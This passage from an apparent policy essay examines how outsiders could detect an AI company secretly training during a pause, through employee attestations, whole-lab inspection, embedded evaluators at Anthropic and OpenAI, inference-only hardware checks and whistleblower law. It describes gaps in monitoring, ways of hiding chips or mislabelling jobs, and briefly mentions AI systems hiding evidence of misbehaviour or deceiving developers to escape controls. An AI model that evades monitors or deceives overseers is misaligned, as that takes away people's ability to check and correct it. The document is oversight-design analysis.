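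There is no sign that AT&T explained the room to its ordinary technicians, but it did not hide everything from them. Klein said in a sworn statement that his manager had told him the NSA was coming to interview a colleague for a "special job" in the room. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued AT&T over the surveillance, summarises that part of the statement in its timeline entry *NSA Interviews AT&T Employees For A "Special Job" at AT&T*. According to a court brief published by EFF, AT&T never told Klein to treat what he knew as classified.

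In January 2006, Klein took documents about the room's construction to EFF's lawyers, and the press reported his allegations that April. By then, Americans had been discussing the government's surveillance for months. A technician is more likely to understand the significance of a split cable after reading in a newspaper that the government is copying people's communications. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might remember an odd job on the cluster and understand it only after hearing about a suspected violation.

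Klein could follow the cables and see that they carried a copy of the traffic, but he could not see what the machines in the room did with it. A cluster engineer who knows where data goes and how many chips are busy, but can't read the program, is in a similar position. Klein's documents let other people examine what he had only partly seen, which made his account far more useful than his suspicions alone would have been.

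### An unverified allegation about Huawei

The only case about training AI models is also the least certain. In 2025, someone claiming to work for the Chinese company Huawei anonymously published an account of its Pangu models on GitHub. Nobody has publicly confirmed the author's identity or the main claims. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) summarises the account in English and warns that the translation may contain mistakes.

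The author alleges that a Huawei team called the Small Model Lab took finished weights from other companies' models and presented the results as its own. The team supposedly began with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and later used DeepSeek-V3. The author heard from colleagues that it deliberately trained on poor data to disguise where the weights had come from. If the allegations are true, this was the reverse of hiding a prohibited run, because Huawei's managers and customers believed in a large pretraining run that never happened.

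According to the account, the people best placed to be suspicious were on another team, which was struggling to train large models from scratch on Huawei's own chips. They knew how long such training took, so they could see that the Small Model Lab was progressing remarkably fast. Staff at an AI company could make a similar comparison if one team produced a better model during a pause without any visible means of training it.

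The allegation became public after outsiders compared the models. A group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain parameters of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model and those of Qwen 2.5 14B, where similar models usually score no higher than 0.7. A high correlation may suggest a common origin but does not prove one, since the result depends on which parameters one compares and how. Huawei denied building the model on another company's, but acknowledged referring to openly published code, which it described as common practice.

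If the allegation is true, the weights kept a trace of their history that the team could not fully remove, and outsiders could find it once Huawei had released the model. If it is false, the case shows that an anonymous insider and a striking statistic can make an innocent company look guilty. Someone judging a claim about a prohibited run would have to consider both possibilities.

### How an AI company differs

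The two state programmes could keep people quiet in ways that no company can. The Soviet Union and the wartime United States had secrecy laws, security services and closed sites, and a Soviet scientist who talked risked far more than losing a job. An AI company can dismiss an employee, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in 2026, and it can sue. Both are serious threats, but many people would risk them to expose something they thought dangerous. If a government wanted the training to continue and declared it secret, the company would be closer to AT&T, a private business with a security agency as its partner.

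Staff of AI companies can also leave easily. Pasechnik had to flee his country before he could speak, whereas an AI researcher can often join a competitor within weeks. The Intercept knew of six people who had left Google between December 2018 and March 2019, and reported that several recent resignations were partly over Dragonfly. But departures do not always reveal a secret. The head of Volkswagen's engine department changed three times, and nobody told the regulators. A wave of unexplained resignations during a pause would be worth asking about, but a lack of resignations would be little evidence that nothing was being hidden.

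Shared digital records make it easier for employees to discover hidden work, provided they can open the records. A worker at Oak Ridge could not have searched the Manhattan Project's files, but Google's employees counted changes to the code of a project they did not work on. Digital records are also hard to destroy completely, as Volkswagen staff discovered after deleting their documents. In both respects an AI company resembles Google more than Biopreparat.

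Legal penalties varied most. Volkswagen had broken a law with a precise limit, and it agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones. Six of its executives and employees faced criminal charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Dragonfly led to protests and hostile questions in Congress, but no such prosecution. A company that broke a voluntary pause might mainly risk its reputation, while one that defied a legal order could face penalties closer to Volkswagen's.

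Heavy penalties discourage people from starting a violation, but they can also keep participants quiet once it has begun. The Volkswagen employees who deleted documents were protecting themselves as well as the company. An engineer who joined a prohibited run early, perhaps without understanding the rules, might be afraid to report it later.

These secrets also lasted much longer than a hidden training run would take. Google kept Dragonfly from most of its staff for more than 18 months, the Manhattan Project stayed secret for about three years, and Volkswagen's software went undetected for about nine. The largest hidden run considered earlier would take 90 days. If it stayed hidden for as long as any of these, the training would finish before the run was discovered. The company might then have to delete the model or explain itself.

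### The concealments nobody discovered

These cases cannot show how often concealment succeeds. Each is known only because somebody exposed, alleged or announced it, so the list leaves out any work that stayed secret.

Known cases cannot show how often hidden projects are exposed, because we don't know how many companies were never caught. Suppose four companies were caught hiding a forbidden project. The rate of exposure would be 40 percent if ten companies had hidden one, but 4 percent if a hundred had. A historian would find the same four cases either way, and adding more known cases would not help without knowing how many went undetected.

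The ways in which known secrets came out are a biased sample too. Secrets that leave physical evidence, such as exhaust gas or an outbreak of disease, are more likely to become known than secrets that leave only computer files. So are projects that upset the people who worked on them. A prohibited run by a small, loyal team might leave no physical evidence and upset nobody on the team. Volkswagen and Dragonfly therefore don't show that outside measurement or an angry employee usually exposes a secret.

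Honest cases are also missing, because there is rarely a story to tell when a company says it has stopped a project and really has, even if some employees had doubts. Dragonfly is known partly because employees disputed Google's word, and Google may have been telling the truth. Leaving out honest cases makes companies look less trustworthy than they are. Leaving out secrets that were never discovered has the opposite effect, and there is no way to know which error is larger.

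The cases are still good evidence of what is possible. Dozens of people at Volkswagen, an ordinary company, kept an illegal secret for nine years, even though some of them objected to it. Google employees outside a project were able to test what management told them about it, though their test was inconclusive.

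## Which arrangements would make concealment harder?

Like the Google employees who checked on Dragonfly, the staff of an AI company can check a claim only against records they can open. Anyone who wants to rely on staff during a pause should first establish which employees will answer questions and what those employees can see.

### Whose signatures to ask for

Scher suggests that companies regularly submit attestations from several independent employees, for example five or more from different divisions. Each would state that no research forbidden by an international agreement is under way or planned. He calls this cheap to implement but thinks it "would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary". Such a company could pick five people who know nothing about the forbidden work or who are willing to lie. Choosing them from different divisions wouldn't prevent this, because a lawyer,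 a recruiter, a designer, a salesperson and a researcher would satisfy the rule but might see almost nothing of the clusters.

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice matters. An outsider again thinks a prohibited run is 20 percent likely, and five researchers from one permitted project honestly sign that they saw none. Each would have a 10 percent chance of noticing such a run. Because they use the same tools and hear the same gossip, whatever hides the run from one of them usually hides it from the others, so the chance that at least one would notice is perhaps 15 percent. Their signatures lower the outsider's estimate to about 18 percent.

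The outsider could instead ask five people who see different parts of the company. Suppose the engineer who runs the scheduler would have a 50 percent chance of noticing the run, a data engineer 25 percent, a finance analyst 20 percent, a data-centre operator 15 percent and a security engineer 10 percent. If these chances are independent, all five would miss the run 23 percent of the time, and signatures from all five would lower the estimated chance of a hidden run to about 5 percent.

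In practice the chances are not independent, because one good cover story can satisfy several people. If there is a 40 percent chance that the company's explanation would satisfy all five, the estimate falls only to about 12 percent. If the explanation is poor but the scheduler engineer belongs to the secret project and lies, the other four lower it to about 10 percent. Both results are much lower than the researchers' 18 percent. The outsider should therefore choose the roles, and preferably the names as well, and give the company little time to prepare.

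Few employees could know that nothing forbidden is "planned" anywhere in their company, so a narrow statement about what they checked is easier to sign truthfully and more useful to the reader. For a pause on pretraining from 1 March to 31 May, the five might sign the following statement.

| Signatory | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scheduler engineer | "I could see every job on clusters A, B and C throughout the period. I opened each one that used more than 500 GPUs for over a day, and none was pretraining. I have no access to other clusters." |
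| Finance analyst | "I compared the GPU-hours we bought, including short-term rentals, with the hours charged to each team. They differed by 4 percent. I relied on the teams' own descriptions of their work." |
| Data engineer | "My team delivered no new pretraining data, and I know of no other team that did. I can't see who uses the data we delivered earlier." |
| Security engineer | "Our monitoring covers every cluster and cloud account I know of. I attach the list. I did not examine what individual jobs were computing." |
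| Data-centre operator | "I supply the buildings that house clusters A, B and C. I attach their daily power use. I don't know what the machines were running." |

These statements can expose a problem that none of the signatories has noticed. If the finance analyst's bills cover a million GPUs and clusters A, B and C contain 840,000, the outsider can ask where the other 160,000 are. Those GPUs would be almost enough for the largest run considered earlier. The outsider would also have reason to ask about the finance analyst's 4 percent, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would take only 3.2 percent of a fleet that size.

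Signed statements are also more credible if people are punished for signing false ones. Scher points to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies personally certify financial reports every quarter and face criminal penalties for false statements. A similar rule for a pause would give executives a strong reason to find out what their staff were doing. Junior engineers might refuse to sign under such a threat unless the statement covered only what they had checked themselves.

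### Whole-lab inspection

A 2026 proposal called whole-lab inspection would have outside inspectors look for prohibited work themselves instead of relying on what employees chose to check. The inspectors would have physical access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to the company's messages, work logs, code and compute records. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security. Its proponents want the United States and China to agree to inspect each other's leading AI companies, though they think one government could quickly start by inspecting companies in its own country.

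The proponents argue that AI companies already collect most of the information inspectors would need. They believe that most of these companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and that all of them log experiments and submitted jobs. Inspectors could question employees and use AI agents to search the records for signs of a violation. The proponents conclude that an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to hide.

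The case for inspection is convincing for a large pretraining run on a known cluster. An inspector could sort the jobs by size, open the biggest, look at its checkpoints and ask who had requested it. Compartmentalization would not keep her out, and she could detect a false label by reading the code. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of finding such a run, finding none would lower the estimated probability that one exists from 20 percent to about 1 percent.

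The claim is weaker for small runs. An RL job on a few hundred GPUs, labelled as evaluation, might be one of thousands of jobs that week. The proponents want inspectors to start with the jobs that use the most computing, so they could take a long time to reach a small one. If inspectors would find such a run 40 percent of the time, finding nothing would lower the estimate only to about 13 percent. Even so, inspectors who can read plans and messages are more likely than a cluster engineer to learn a job's purpose, and some pauses depend on purpose.

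A common objection is that inspectors would learn the company's trade secrets. Proponents of inspection reply that foreign governments can already steal most of these secrets by hacking or bribing staff, so inspection would change little. That reply may satisfy two governments that spy on each other, but a company may worry more about an inspector who later joins a competitor. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions that AI companies have this fear about outside evaluators. Scher describes a less intrusive method, in which an AI system screens all the code and reports only possible violations. Inspectors would then need to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the AI system.

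Inspectors can't examine a site they don't know about. Proponents answer that a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so governments could compare production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, then check satellite images and electricity use. A critic objects that a government could classify a site and keep inspectors out. One reply is that refusing inspectors would itself justify pressuring that government.

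These comparisons would leave some chips unaccounted for. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal analysis of ways to verify what chips are doing, assumes that a developer might hide about 5 percent of its chips. Its author expects chips to be easier to count than hidden weapons, whose number intelligence agencies have typically misjudged by about 15 percent. For a company with one million H100s, 5 percent is 50,000 chips. Those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, but the 5 × 10^26 run would take more than nine months.

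Incomplete logs are another problem. METR and Redwood Research estimated that OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents could have checked only about 75 to 94 percent of internal traffic from its more powerful models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. Because this system tracks what agents do rather than which jobs are using the chips, its gaps are only weak evidence about the scheduler's records. But they show that a company can lack a full view of its own systems even when it has good reason to want one.

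Whole-lab inspection would partly address this problem because inspectors would not rely on logs alone. If an inspector found a hall full of busy machines and no matching job in the scheduler, the missing record would be evidence. Scher also suggests that companies keep a cryptographically signed record of their code for later audit. A developer could not rewrite this record undetected, but could leave something out of it.

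Even complete logs need somebody to read them. Three outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong. Whole-lab inspectors would stay much longer but have far more to read.

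The proposal would let inspectors use the company's own AI agents for this work. In an October 2026 note, METR warned that AI systems could hide evidence of misbehaviour and recommended treating the tools that observe them as critical to security. Inspectors searching for a prohibited run would have another reason to bring their own tools, because the company controls its agents and might want the search to fail.

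### What evaluators can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

No AI company has accepted whole-lab inspection, but METR's work at Anthropic shares some of its features. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company has begun to give METR "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that the company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

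Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Infobae lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as exceptions. CNA says Anthropic may remove information on the same subjects from METR's published reports. Both restrictions may apply.

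The architecture exception could make a prohibited run easier to hide. The code that trains a model usually specifies that model's architecture, so staff could have a legitimate reason not to show METR the code that would reveal what the job was.

It is unclear whether METR can see Anthropic's compute records. Anthropic says it cannot share "compute or training information" with the public and instead gives evaluators deep access, which suggests METR may see some of it. But neither news report lists scheduler logs, power readings or chip budgets among the things METR received. If "comparable" tools means the tools of the risk-assessment teams, whether METR can see these records depends on what those teams can open. Someone relying on METR during a pause should ask it directly.

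Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a detailed report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether important findings depended on redacted evidence.

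If METR investigated a pause on the same terms, the public might read that it had found no prohibited run but see little of the evidence. The finding could still be valuable because METR employees don't depend on Anthropic for their careers, as Anthropic's own staff do, and could warn readers if something important was missing. But readers would have to trust METR's competence because they could not check its reasoning.

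OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research gave the evaluators less freedom. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and that they used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information.

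The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers could not conclude from their silence that the summary was complete. METR briefly describes the exercise as a stress test of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring, and neither that description nor the press accounts mention compute records. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether OpenAI could have hidden a training run from its evaluators.

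In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of possible access, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with staff. Checkpoints and training data could be strong evidence of a prohibited run. The list does not include compute records, although each assessor's access depends on the task.

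METR's first task covers only OpenAI's largest RL run so far. METR can sample that run's checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records. It might learn a great deal about the run this way without finding out whether there are others. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and that Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company, which would probably include a prohibited model.

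Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control. The team has the right to explain publicly how its access was limited. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can choose which employees the team speaks to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons.

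If a cluster engineer who isn't on the approved list told the Apollo team about a suspicious job, the team would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with her, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI would then learn that she had come forward, which could worry her if she remembered the three safety researchers it had fired. Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so.

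OpenAI told reporters that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the list, and that it expects the arrangement to deepen. It also makes sense to confirm an employee's story before publishing it, since she may have misunderstood the job. But during a dispute over a pause, the company would control both the list of witnesses and the quickest way to corroborate what they said. Direct access to the scheduler's records would give Apollo another way to check her account.

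Giving assessors access to internal messages might also help. An employee who never thought of contacting an evaluator might still have complained to colleagues that a strange job was delaying her work. HeadTopics quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor has access to OpenAI's Slack.

### Checking that chips run only inference

If a pause banned all training but allowed companies to serve customers, technical checks could reduce the need to trust staff. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines several checks that rely on servers exchanging much less data during inference, most of it text, than during large-scale training.

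The simplest arrangement is to remove the fast cables between racks of servers. These carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and slower ones could limit the flow to 100 megabytes a second. A device on each rack's connection could reduce it to about 100 kilobytes a second. That should be enough for text, since Google's traffic works out at roughly 20 kilobytes of input a second for a rack with the computing power of 100 H100s. But these limits alone would probably not slow RL much, because much of an RL run is inference, and RL needs less communication than pretraining.

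The author therefore considers three stronger checks and thinks any one of them would substantially slow training with today's methods if it met a demanding threshold.

| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Proof of work or memory | Declared inference accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation |
| Memory wipes | Inspectors clear the servers' memory every few minutes |
| Recomputing outputs | Less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry hidden data |

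To recompute outputs, inspectors would first ask the company which model a server is running. They would record the server's traffic, choose some of the requests at random, and run them again on a trusted copy of the model. The answers should match, but small differences in hardware can change a model's output, and current prototypes leave about 1 percent of the traffic unexplained. Reaching the threshold would require a hundredfold improvement.

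For proof of work, inspectors first confirm that the declared model produced the answers, then measure how much computing all the requests needed and compare it with what the servers could have done. Ten thousand GPUs provide 240,000 GPU-hours a day. If the verified requests needed 230,000, they would account for about 96 percent of that capacity, just above the threshold.

But chips that serve customers are rarely that busy, so an honest company could fail the check. Measuring memory might work better, since a loaded model takes up memory even when nobody is using it.

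To wipe GPU memory, inspectors would have the GPUs fill it with random data generated from a number the inspectors choose. They would then ask for small pieces of the data at unpredictable times. A GPU that had not stored the data could not reproduce it quickly enough. The wipe would have to cover more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory, because a small model can fit in the memory left unwiped. It would erase any unapproved model or checkpoint on the server, and the company would then reload the approved model.

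The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds, and at first called it an open question whether anyone could introduce such checks quickly. In a later addition to the post, the author calls the measures feasible on short notice, with proof of memory and recomputation the most promising, and predicts that some prototypes will appear within months. These are one person's judgements after about a week of research. The author also warns that better training methods might need much less communication, and guesses that developing them would take at least a year unless AI systems did the research.

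The 95 percent threshold is meant only to slow training. At a company with one million H100s, the remaining 5 percent is 50,000 chips. The checks also cannot help if the pause permits fine-tuning or small training runs on the same machines. A company could set aside certain clusters for inference only, which would leave fewer machines for inspectors and employees to watch, but someone would still have to confirm that the list of clusters was complete.

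### Would the law protect an engineer who reports a suspicious job?

An engineer who notices a suspicious computing job may want to report it before anyone asks her to sign a statement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects some employees who make such reports. The law, enacted in September 2025, took effect in January 2026.

The act bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against a "covered employee" for making certain reports, and from using a contract to prevent those reports. It defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or from losing control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

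A cluster engineer is responsible for keeping machines working, so she would probably not be covered unless her duties also included dealing with such incidents. A safety researcher who studies loss of control almost certainly would be covered. Of the five people in the earlier example, the security engineer has the strongest claim to coverage, because protecting the weights is a way of managing the risk of theft. The scheduler engineer, who was the most likely to notice the run, has a much weaker claim.

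A covered employee who makes a report must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Secretly continuing to train does not automatically meet either condition. But the act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. If a company claimed to have paused training because of such a risk, an employee could argue that the claim broke this rule, though a court would have to decide.

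Employees are protected when they report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors or covered colleagues with the authority to investigate. That protection does not extend to reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The Attorney General might well be interested, since ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what it called a loss of control of its AI systems.

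An older provision of California's Labor Code protects employees in general, including cluster engineers, when they report to a public authority or a superior what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. A secret run would probably qualify if a government had ordered the pause, but it might not if the company had only made a voluntary promise.

A law for training pauses could instead protect anyone who reports a suspected prohibited run in good faith, whatever their job. It could also reward them. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards like these only work if breaking the pause carries a financial penalty, and a voluntary promise normally has none.

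A company could take a simpler step without a new law. Scher notes that in 1973 the director of the CIA ordered all employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. A chief executive who announces a pause could likewise instruct all staff in writing to report any job that seems to break it, even if their manager ordered the work, and tell them which outside evaluator they may contact.
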